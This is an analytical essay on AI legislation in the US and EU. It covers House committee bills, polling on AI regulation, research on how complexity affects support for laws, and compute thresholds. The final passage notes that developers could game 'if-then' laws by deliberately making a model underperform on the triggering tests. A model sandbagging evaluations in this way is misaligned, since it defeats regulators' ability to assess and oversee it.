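| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Set up a voluntary programme for reporting flaws | 29–0 |
| Workforce for AI Trust Act | Fund fellowships and training | 35–0 |
| Data Center Energy Measurement and Standards Act | Improve measurement of data centres' energy and water use | 34–1 |
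| FRONTIER Act | Require transparency, incident reports and audits from frontier developers | None |

None of the committee-approved bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte said at the time that the pieces could be recombined into one bill for a floor vote in December. On 24 November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

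The FRONTIER Act has made less progress. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported its introduction on 23 July, and the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By 26 November, Trahan had published a summary of a revised version but no bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

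Splitting the draft therefore let its easier parts through committee, but left the main duties on frontier developers in a separate bill. A large package can help a disputed provision pass, because members who want the scholarships may accept the audits to get them. Recombining the bills in December would restore that advantage, but would also give opponents of any one part a reason to block the whole package.

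Even the easy bills left questions about funding and staffing unresolved. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office within NIST. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying it was not yet possible to know how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, because the right number was unclear.

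If a legislator trained in AI could not settle those figures, few of his colleagues could have. But the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money and warned against authorising CAISI in a way that might "undermine future progress on the bill". Worry about losing votes was probably one reason for waiting.

Committees also protect their jurisdiction. Lau and colleagues report that after Democrats won the House in November 2026, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against creating a special panel on AI because it would take over some of their work. Without such a panel, the next broad AI bill will again have to deal with multiple committees.

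Size and divided jurisdiction do not explain every delay, though. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers one subject and went to one House committee in May 2025. By late November 2026, that committee had not held a markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it. The Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act and the NSF AI Education Act in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), and both were back before it two years later.

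The Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340), which concerns who pays for the power grid upgrades that data centres need, passed the House by 417 to 3 on 16 September 2026. The AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act has the next bill number, so members introduced the two at about the same time. Both had almost unanimous support, but only the Ratepayer Protection Act had reached the floor by then, probably because voters care about their electricity bills and not about the format of federal data. Senate Democrats then blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

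### Fear of blame

Legislators who vote for a rule share responsibility for what it does, and those who cannot explain the rule will struggle to defend it if it goes wrong. Declining to support an obscure bill is much safer, because hardly anyone will notice.

There is little direct evidence that legislators reason this way about AI, though Zelizer's results are consistent with the idea. Support rose when he explained the bills, so uncertainty had been holding some legislators back, and he notes that risk-averse legislators may delay proposals they are unsure about. The drafting flaw also put some of them off. But a conscientious legislator with no fear of blame would also hold back from supporting a bill they did not understand.

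Legislators can also avoid blame by passing a vague law and leaving the technical decisions to an agency. New York City's council passed such a law on bias audits, but it could just as well have done so to save time, and the vote alone does not show which motive mattered.

### Objections to complexity and objections to substance

The ten bills in the House Science Committee suggest that complexity is not the main obstacle. If it were, technical bills should struggle even when they impose no burden, and simple duties should pass easily even when they are burdensome. Several of the ten bills deal with specialised matters, such as common definitions of AI flaws or metrics for data centres' energy use, yet none received more than one vote against. Most fund research and training or set up voluntary programmes. The committee's members may also be unusually comfortable with technical subjects,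 since it oversees research and has little to do with regulating companies.

Legislators at the same markup also disagreed about what the data-centre bill should cover. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted it to help NIST understand how energy and water use affects surrounding communities. She said the Republican majority had threatened to withdraw the whole bill if she offered the amendment. Representative Lofgren's office also complained that Republicans had voted down or barred several Democratic proposals. Measuring the effects on communities is not obviously harder than measuring the energy use itself, but the results could be used against data centres.

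Opponents of the Great American AI Act also objected mainly to its substance. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes two AI safety groups that criticised the draft on the day of its release. Both opposed preempting state laws and one also wanted stronger protections, but neither objected to the draft's length of 269 pages.

Jacobson and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence on where party divisions come from. They identify four things that can turn an AI bill into a partisan fight:

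- how its supporters define the problem
- what policy tool it uses
- which groups take part in the debate
- which existing area of policy it becomes attached to, such as policing or insurance

In their survey, 65 percent of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 45 percent would support requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products. Neither result differed significantly between the parties. But 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight, compared with 38 percent of Republicans.

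In Illinois, a simple reporting duty drew partisan opposition. A 2019 law, passed with support from both parties, required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. In 2021 the legislature considered an amendment that would require employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and people hired if they relied only on AI to decide whom to interview in person. The amendment required only counting and had no fee, certification or enforcement provision. Some legislators still called it an unacceptable burden on small businesses, and a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. Dislike of reporting duties and disagreement about racial discrimination can explain that opposition, but complexity cannot.

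A 2021 Colorado bill required insurers to test their AI systems for discrimination and report the results. Insurance associations and chambers of commerce opposed it or wanted radical changes, while civil-rights and consumer groups supported it, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later the legislature paused purchases of facial recognition technology by police and public schools and set up interim regulation. This was arguably a stronger intervention, yet more Republicans supported it. Six academics gave evidence in favour and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. The technology's users were divided, whereas the insurers had been united. The bills also differed in many other ways, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

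In Idaho, objections to a mandate's complexity were mixed with objections to its substance. A 2019 bill on software that assesses whether a defendant should be released before trial originally required proof that such tools were "free of bias". Some opponents questioned whether anyone could prove this. Others denied that racial bias was a problem, or argued that the existing bail system was more unfair than any algorithm. After the bill only narrowly passed its committee, its sponsor removed the requirement. The amended version, which gave the public access to the documents behind the tools with no exception for trade secrets, passed unanimously.

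Idaho gives advocates of simple rules only limited support. The legislature replaced a difficult technical mandate with a duty that anyone could understand, but the change also removed the argument about race. The bill had a powerful ally in the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail. The coalition's director helped draft the bill and testified for it. Risk-assessment software threatened these companies' business, so they had good reason to support regulating it, however technical the rules.

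Jacobson and colleagues suspect that agreement on mild measures such as notification and disclosure can be a "pseudo-consensus". Some Democrats may accept a weak law as a step towards a stronger one, while some Republicans may accept it to prevent one. Positions can also change with the subject. According to Tech Policy Press (2026), both parties supported state bills on companion chatbots in 2026, but Republican-backed bills were more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight. Checking users' ages is technically harder than displaying a warning that a chatbot is not human, so Republicans were apparently willing to impose a demanding requirement when they cared enough about its purpose.

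Most of this evidence suggests that legislators object to what mandates would do, and that complexity mainly affects how long a bill takes and what its sponsors cut from it. But the state cases may understate the role of complexity, because Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, and so would have missed any that died because nobody on the committee understood them.

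## What the public wants and what complexity does to support

Legislators who doubt a technical mandate also have to consider their voters, most of whom want more regulation of AI. But polls that measure only support for more regulation do not show what people want that regulation to do, or whether they would prefer a simple law to a detailed one.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a conjoint experiment on what kind of AI regulation people prefer. In December 2025, 14,239 adults in seven countries each chose between proposals in nine pairs, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. The proposals' features varied at random, which let the researchers isolate the effect of each feature. A proposal could aim at people's safety or at innovation, come from government authorities or technology firms, and apply nationally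 or internationally.

Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. That gap was about four times as large as the gap between government and company control, or between international and national rules. In many pairs both proposals had the same aim, which makes the gap smaller. A gap of this size implies that when the aims differed, respondents chose the safety proposal about 60 percent of the time.

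The table shows each country's average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7, and which version of each feature people preferred.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Government | National |
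| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

The demand for safety is the most consistent result, although in China it could be due to chance. The preference for government control appeared in four of the seven countries, and it disappeared when the question was about AI at work. Respondents favoured international rules in every country except China and the United States, the two leading AI powers.

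Respondents with a high level of education, a high income and a managerial or professional job had a weaker preference for safety than other respondents and a stronger preference for government control. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance, so the result needs confirmation. If it holds, legislators, who often come from this group, may underestimate how much their voters care about safety.

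The experiment did not vary how simple the proposals were. Lundgren and Tallberg limited each one to three features so that respondents could follow it. Even then, about 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding check of whether they had read a question to the end, though excluding them barely changed the results.

### Slowing AI and banning it

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 to compare support for soft measures, which slow AI development without direct enforcement, with support for strong ones, such as a ban on advanced AI. It found broad support for regulation. People who saw AI as risky or trusted the government were more likely to favour both slowing AI and banning advanced systems. Those who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions.

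Lundgren and Tallberg, by contrast, found that trust in the government or in technology firms made no significant difference to whether people thought AI needed regulation. Differences in the questions asked probably explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Someone who trusts AI companies can easily agree that AI "requires regulation", because the phrase could mean almost anything, but will be less happy with a ban on those companies' main product. Bullock and colleagues' data are also two years older and come from one country.

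By September 2026 most Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, according to a survey of 2,051 adults described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most also thought the United States needed AI to stay competitive and had to develop it faster than China. These answers are compatible with support for banning advanced AI, because someone can want to keep today's systems and still oppose building much more powerful ones. But they mean that campaigners for a pause cannot count everyone who worries about AI as a supporter.

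*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the survey organisation NORC in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) notes that keeping AI under human control and protecting workers were priorities for about eight in ten people. Slightly fewer than half considered it highly important for the government to promote competition with China. Most people in the CBS poll thought America must stay ahead of China, so many apparently agree with that goal without ranking it very high.

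Many Americans fear that AI will cause human extinction, but more worry about hacking and job losses. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, describes an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* in which 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. A law against one of these dangers would do little about the others, so voters who all want "safety" may want different laws.

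The polls also do not show that people specifically want simple rules. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a Harris survey for a Harvard research centre in which 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. An agency is easy to picture, but it would still have to decide what the rules require. Supporting an agency is therefore closer to supporting a principle-based framework than to supporting a ban, though a voter could want both.

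### Agreement and votes

Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12 percent want less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator also publishes advice on political messaging, which is a reason for some caution about its choice of questions, but other pollsters have found similar majorities. Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025, and stood at 74 percent among Democrats, 56 percent among independents and 61 percent among Republicans. People most trusted independent experts from outside the government and the industry to regulate AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) found that distrust of large technology companies also crossed party lines.

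Politicians would normally find a majority of this size hard to resist, but agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. Legislators care about how many people would change their vote over the issue. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritise AI but still rank it below inflation and the economy.

A small opposition can outweigh a large majority if it cares more. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2 percent of people who want more regulation would switch their vote over AI, as would 15 percent of those who want less. The switchers who want more regulation would then be 1.3 percent of all voters, and those who want less would be 1.8 percent, so a candidate could suffer a net loss of votes by siding with the position that is more than five times as popular. Companies that would have to comply with a law can also spend money opposing it,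 which voter surveys do not measure.

In the Associated Press poll, 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either major party was better on the issue. Voters unhappy about AI therefore have no obvious party to support.

Data centres may be an exception. According to the ABC poll, about two-thirds of Americans oppose building new ones, and opposition is higher when the site is in their own community. Unlike a model evaluation, a data centre is visible from the road and may affect people's electricity bills. By October 2026 data centres had become prominent in major election campaigns, which is consistent with how quickly the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act. This is some evidence that a concrete subject helps an issue win votes, but little evidence about whether the law itself has to be simple, since deciding who should pay for a grid upgrade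 can be quite technical.

### Complexity in real votes

Swiss voters decide directly on many laws, so researchers can study how complexity affects real votes. Hessami and Resnjanskij (2018), in *Complex Ballot Propositions, Individual Voting Behavior, and Status quo Bias*, analysed 223 federal referendums held between 1981 and 2010. They measured each proposition's complexity by the number of words about it in the explanatory booklet that the government sends every household before a referendum, and combined this measure with surveys of how people had voted.

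They expected complexity to strengthen status quo bias, an exaggerated preference for keeping things as they are. Working out what a proposition would do takes effort, and someone who finds the present situation tolerable may reject the proposition without making that effort, even if the change would have benefited them. In a Swiss referendum, a "no" vote always keeps the existing law, so it is the natural choice for people who are unsure.

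The data fit this account. Moving a proposition from the 10th to the 90th percentile of complexity would reduce approval by 5.6 percentage points. A proposition with 54 percent support would then fall to 48.4 percent and fail. Hessami and Resnjanskij estimate that an additional 12 percent of the propositions in their sample would have failed.

Complexity also keeps some people from voting. Those who stay at home would have been more likely to vote for the status quo, so their absence partly offsets the rise in "no" votes. Ignoring this would exaggerate complexity's effect on referendum results by almost 50 percent. Less educated voters were more likely than highly educated ones to abstain or vote "no", and the difference was twice as large for very complex propositions as for very simple ones.

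The length of a booklet is a crude measure of complexity, but people who had not read the booklet reacted to complexity in the same way as people who had. This suggests that the word count reflects how complicated the proposition was, and that voters were not just tired of reading. Hessami and Resnjanskij also found no sign that the government made propositions complicated to steer the vote. But complexity was not randomly assigned. A proposition that needs a long explanation may also change more things, and some voters may have understood the changes and disliked them.

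### Complex wording

Experiments can come closer to separating a policy's wording from its content. In *Power to the People?*, Shockley and Fairdosi (2015) gave 198 people a description of energy technologies that their state might adopt. Half read a version full of technical terms, which explained a biofuel using hydrolysis and enzymes. The others read that bacteria break down plant material and turn it into fuel, much as fermentation produces alcoholic drinks.

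On seven-point scales, people who read the technical version were less willing to vote on the policy (4.83 compared with 5.52) and liked it slightly less (4.77 compared with 5.08). The plain version may have made the fuel seem more familiar as well as easier to understand. But Shockley and Fairdosi also found lower approval and less willingness to vote when a policy appeared in a font that was hard to read. Since the font doesn't change the policy, difficulty of reading seems to matter in itself.

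The technical version also made people trust the state's energy agencies more (4.32 compared with 3.93). Shockley and Fairdosi had predicted this, on the theory that people who feel they cannot understand or control something prefer to believe that a competent institution can. Confusing people about AI might similarly make them more willing to leave it to an agency, even while reducing their support for a particular bill. But the greater trust did not explain why people were less willing to vote.

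Defining technical terms may not help readers much. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* reports an experiment with 650 people in which jargon made scientific information harder to process even when readers had the definitions. The experiment measured interest in science rather than support for laws, but the lists of definitions in bills probably also help ordinary readers less than drafters hope.

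An experiment published in 2017 suggests that complex language weakens both positive and negative judgments of a policy. People with different views of a policy read a description of it in simple or complex words. Complex wording led those who already agreed with the policy, or had no opinion, to rate it less favourably, and made those who disagreed less hostile. People appear to give information less weight when it is hard to understand.

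This can also explain Shockley and Fairdosi's results. Most participants liked the energy policy, and those who read the technical version rated it slightly lower, but still above the middle of the scale. For AI regulation, weaker opinions on both sides would probably hurt supporters more than opponents, since there are far more supporters. They might also reduce the controversy over a bill, so a sponsor who fears a campaign against one unpopular duty could have some reason to describe it in dull technical language.

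People with firm opinions may react less to complex language. Hansford and Coe (2019), in *Linguistic Complexity, Information Processing, and Public Acceptance of Supreme Court Decisions*, described two court decisions in simpler or more complex language. Complex language reduced acceptance of the less polarising decision. AI does not yet divide American voters as sharply as some older issues do, so voters may still be fairly sensitive to how a bill is described.

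### Packages with many parts

A law can also be complex because it contains many measures, each of them easy to understand. Fesenfeld (2022), in *The effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy*, studied this with 9,115 people in Germany and the United States. The policies aimed to reduce either meat consumption or the use of cars that run on fossil fuels. There were four types of measure:

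- government support for low-emission alternatives
- stricter standards for producers
- taxes on meat or fuel
- restrictions on consumers, such as car-free days in city centres

All respondents first chose between proposals with one measure each. A random third then chose between packages that combined the four types at different levels of strictness. They also rated how effective each proposal would be and how much it would restrict their own lives.

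People in both countries considered packages more restrictive than single measures, by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale in Germany and 0.16 in the United States. Germans also considered packages more effective, by 0.12 points. Americans rated them only 0.08 points more effective, a difference that could be due to chance. These differences are small, but among Americans, adding measures raised the perceived burden more clearly than the perceived benefit.

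Each measure had less influence on people's choices when it was part of a package. A large tax increase on its own made Americans 27.2 percentage points less likely to choose a proposal, compared with 18.2 points in a package. In Germany the figure fell from 15.0 to 8.9 points. The influence of popular measures shrank more than that of taxes and consumer restrictions. Fesenfeld concludes that people who face a lot of information concentrate on the costly and controversial parts. Some of the overall drop would occur even if everyone read carefully, because the choice also depends on the three other measures in the package, but this doesn't explain why the influence of popular measures shrank more.

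Even so, complexity did not reverse what people wanted. Measures that were popular alone stayed popular in a package, and they could make up for an unpopular one. In Germany, 59 percent would choose a package with a high fuel tax if it also included strong support for cleaner transport, much stricter standards for car producers and no limits on driving into cities. Only 30 percent would choose a simpler package with nothing to compensate for the tax.

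This is a reason not to make every bill as short as possible. A sponsor who removes a popular provision to simplify a bill may leave voters with only the part they dislike.

### Wanting simplicity in general

People often say they want simpler laws but don't want what simplicity would require. *I am a Taxpayer ... Get Me Out of Here?!?* (Blesse, Buhlmann and Doerrenberg, 2023) surveyed 2,432 people in Germany and found that more than two-thirds strongly favoured a simpler income tax system.

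They then described pairs of imaginary taxpayers who were alike except in one respect, and asked whether one of them should pay less. The difference was whether they had to pay for an elderly relative's care, how much they gave to charity, or how far they lived from work. Taxing them differently requires an extra deduction, which complicates the tax system. Only 29.8 percent opposed different treatment in all three cases. Among people who had earlier wanted to abolish every allowance and deduction, 70 percent made at least one exception. The exception for elderly care was the most popular, probably because that cost is largely outside a taxpayer's control.

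Blesse and colleagues also showed some respondents arguments for or against simplification. Arguments against it reduced support, while arguments for it had no effect. Apparently, people already knew the advantages of a simple system and had thought less about what they would lose.

Support for a simple AI rule may be similarly fragile. Someone who wants to ban realistic AI fakes of real people may also want exceptions for satire and for films made with an actor's consent. Each exception is easy to explain and may be popular, but together they make a law that few people can follow. A poll about a one-sentence version of the ban would then overstate support for a ban without exceptions and would not measure support for the longer law.

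### From other fields to AI

Research on energy, climate, tax, court decisions and Swiss referendums on many subjects shows that complexity can lower support and draw attention to costs. The claim that the public is hostile to complex AI laws is still an inference from these other fields, because Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment kept every proposal equally simple and a poll about "more regulation" cannot show whether people object to complexity.

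The effect may be weaker for AI. The taxes and restrictions that reduce support for climate packages fall directly on consumers, while most duties in a frontier safety bill fall on a few large companies, which many voters distrust. The closest equivalent in Fesenfeld's study is stricter standards for meat and car producers, which made people more likely to choose a package, by 9.4 percentage points in Germany and 4.5 in the United States. If complexity leads voters to focus on the costly part of an AI bill, they may find that the cost falls on someone else. But a company could claim that it would have to raise prices or leave the state, which would make voters feel that the cost falls on them too.

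Voters also rarely read bills. They hear about them from journalists, politicians and campaigners, who pick out the parts that suit them. Shockley and Fairdosi quote a Salt Lake City campaign that appealed to voters' confusion about a proposal instead of arguing against its content: "CONFUSED? Many are. Play it Safe—When in Doubt, VOTE NO!" Opponents of a technical AI mandate could do the same, and supporters would need to explain the mandate before they could defend it.

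Status quo bias may also protect a law once it is in force. The same doubt that favours having no law before a complicated AI act passes might make voters who never understood the act wary of repealing it afterwards.

Researchers could directly test how complexity affects support by describing the same AI law, with identical duties and penalties, to randomly chosen groups in either plain or technical words. Other groups could read about one duty or several, to separate the effect of difficult language from that of a longer list. Researchers could also tell some readers of the technical version that an expert they trust supports the law, since legislators who cannot follow a bill often rely on a colleague who can, and voters may rely on experts in a similar way.

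## Compute thresholds: regulating by one number

Rules for dangerous AI models have to specify which models they cover. Nobody can list the dangerous ones in advance, and most tests for dangerous capabilities need a finished model. Since 2023, drafters in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento have therefore used the amount of computation that went into training a model as a proxy.

Compute thresholds use computation as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. The first proxy has reasonable support. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers use more computation to train it. Governments can also measure computation, detect large concentrations of it and deny people access to it, because only a few companies make the chips.

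The second proxy is weaker because two equally capable models can pose very different risks if only one has good safeguards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted".

### Estimating the computation

For a standard language model, engineers use a simple estimate:

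training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs

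6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The total of 2.4 × 10^25 operations is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than a quarter of the American threshold of 10^26. If the developer doubled both the parameters and the tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, still just under the American threshold.

The estimate covers only the main training run. Developers usually refine a model afterward, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act both count the compute used for this refinement. A developer that used 9.6 × 10^25 operations on the main run would therefore cross 10^26 by using another 5 × 10^24 on refinement.

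### Where the numbers stand

| Measure | Threshold in FLOP | Effect of crossing it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes systemic risk | In force, with calls for an update |
| EU guidelines | 10^23 | The model probably counts as general-purpose | Final guidelines of July 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | The developer must report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
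| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The company is a frontier developer | Enacted, with a first review due by 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | The company is a frontier developer | House bill, under revision |

The EU has two thresholds because the AI Act imposes basic duties on all general-purpose models and extra ones on models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute of 10^23 operations is typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. The formula implies a dataset of about 17 trillion tokens for such a model. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's consultation paper had suggested 10^22, so the final guidelines exclude many smaller models that the earlier threshold would have covered.

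The higher threshold has been harder to settle. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes that necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, however, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. The July amendment to the AI Act delayed other duties but not those on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

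In the United States, the compute threshold has stayed at 10^26 while the tests around it have changed. Schuett and colleagues observed that President Biden's 2023 order applied, when issued, to systems more advanced than any in existence. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the federal discussion draft of June 2026 reserved its main duties for frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. By July, Obernolte and Trahan had replaced that test with a combination of revenue and spending on AI.

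### Why politicians accept a threshold

A developer can work out whether it will cross a threshold before it starts training. Suppose, in round figures, that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A cluster of 25,000 such chips would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. The developer has to book the chips and electricity well ahead, so it knows roughly how much compute the training will use. The EU uses this advance knowledge by requiring developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold, even if training is still going on.

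The same invented figures give a rental bill of about $139 million, which a small company could hardly pay. So a compute threshold works much like a cost test, at least when the legislature adopts it. Politicians can use this to answer the complaint that regulation will crush start-ups. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Obernolte as saying that his bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models".

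With a numerical threshold, legislators also don't have to judge danger. Those who disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe can still agree that a law should cover only the biggest models. The definition takes one line, and a journalist can repeat it without explaining how anyone trains a model. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) gives California's figure as "100 septillion computational operations". Few readers will know how large that is, but they can understand that the law covers only very large models.

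A threshold has not been enough to get a bill passed. Utah's HB 286 used the same 10^26 line as California and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require the government to test every model above a compute threshold before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It has little chance of enactment. The failed SB 1047 also had a threshold. Since both successful and failed bills use one, the number probably explains little about which bills become law. It may still matter during drafting, by giving sponsors a definition that companies and colleagues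 will discuss.

### More capability from less computation

Thresholds go out of date because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how the computation needed would fall for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

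| Yearly reduction | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until it needs only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 15 months |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | About 7 months |

Under the threefold estimate, a model as capable as today's 10^26 model would fall below the American threshold almost at once, and after two years would need only slightly more compute than the EU threshold. Under the sixfold estimate, it would by then be well below both. Under the sixtyfold estimate, it would be below even the 10^23 that marks an ordinary general-purpose model in Europe. The sixtyfold estimate is at the extreme end of the range, but a legislature cannot write a sensible schedule of automatic threshold reductions if experts' estimates differ by a factor of 20.

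*The Closing Window* points out that lowering the threshold would work only for a while. As training a dangerous model takes less computation, developers can do it on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics card were eventually enough, regulating by computation would probably become infeasible.

Leading developers keep using more computation, so the largest models move further above the threshold. This is why Bertuzzi expects so many models to pass 10^25. The threshold can therefore become too low for a law meant to cover only the most advanced models, because the amount of computation behind last year's most advanced models soon becomes ordinary. It can at the same time become too high for a law meant to cover every model able to cause a certain harm, because smaller models acquire the same ability.

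Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on which of these aims the legislature had, and setting a single number lets legislators avoid choosing. The EU's law leans towards the first aim, since under it models above the threshold are presumed to match "the most advanced models". American bills define catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, which fits the second aim better.

### Computation outside the count

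A model can also improve without further training. Many current systems produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, or generate several answers and choose the best. The computation used to produce answers is called inference. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example uses about 4 × 10^14 FLOP on a 1,000-token answer, and about a hundred times as much if it first generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning. It may then solve problems that it could not solve before, but its training total remains 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

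*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every threshold regime it examined bases its obligations on training computation and attaches none to inference. One proposed correction, from *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, is to combine the two:

score = a × log(training computation) + b × log(inference computation)

Here a and b are weights. If they are equal, a tenfold increase in inference raises the score as much as a tenfold increase in training. The paper calls this measure imperfect. Somebody would have to choose the weights, and the amount of inference depends on how customers use the model, which the developer cannot know before release. A threshold based on this measure would lose much of its appeal to legislators.

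Distillation can also keep a capable model below a compute threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability. Suppose the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the student has 20 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1 percent of the American threshold. The definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act include later modifications to an existing model but do not mention the computation used to train a separate teacher.

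Fine-tuning someone else's model usually takes less than 1 percent of the original training computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. For a model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 floating-point operations, the limit is 8 × 10^24, and a typical fine-tuning run would use less than 2.4 × 10^23. The high limit spares thousands of companies that make harmless adjustments from a provider's obligations, but it also exempts the few that might remove a model's safeguards with little computation.

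### Leicht's moving target

These gaps all come from assuming that developers improve models mainly by training them for longer. *A Moving Target*, a July 2025 essay by Leicht, argues that AI laws repeatedly target technical designs that are already out of date. The EU first wrote the AI Act around particular uses of AI. When powerful general-purpose models appeared, legislators added compute thresholds and pre-release duties. Developers then shifted towards inference and frequent updates, and the new provisions became confusing too. Leicht thinks that within a year it would have been similarly hard to classify the most advanced models under SB 1047's thresholds.

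He doubts that governments can predict such shifts. The same chips can serve many kinds of AI, so tracking who buys them reveals little about the next design. Waiting for effects on jobs or economic growth would be safer, but a sudden advance could do damage before those effects appeared in the statistics.

Leicht considers two ways to write laws that last longer. The first is to require transparency and protect whistleblowers, which works for almost any design. He thinks these measures make poor politics on their own, because a politician who warns of an enormous danger looks odd proposing a small remedy. The second is a conditional or "if-then" law, which Winter and Bullock prefer for later obligations. Developers could manipulate the tests that trigger it, for instance by deliberately making a model underperform. Politicians would also get little credit for a law that does nothing on the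 day it passes.

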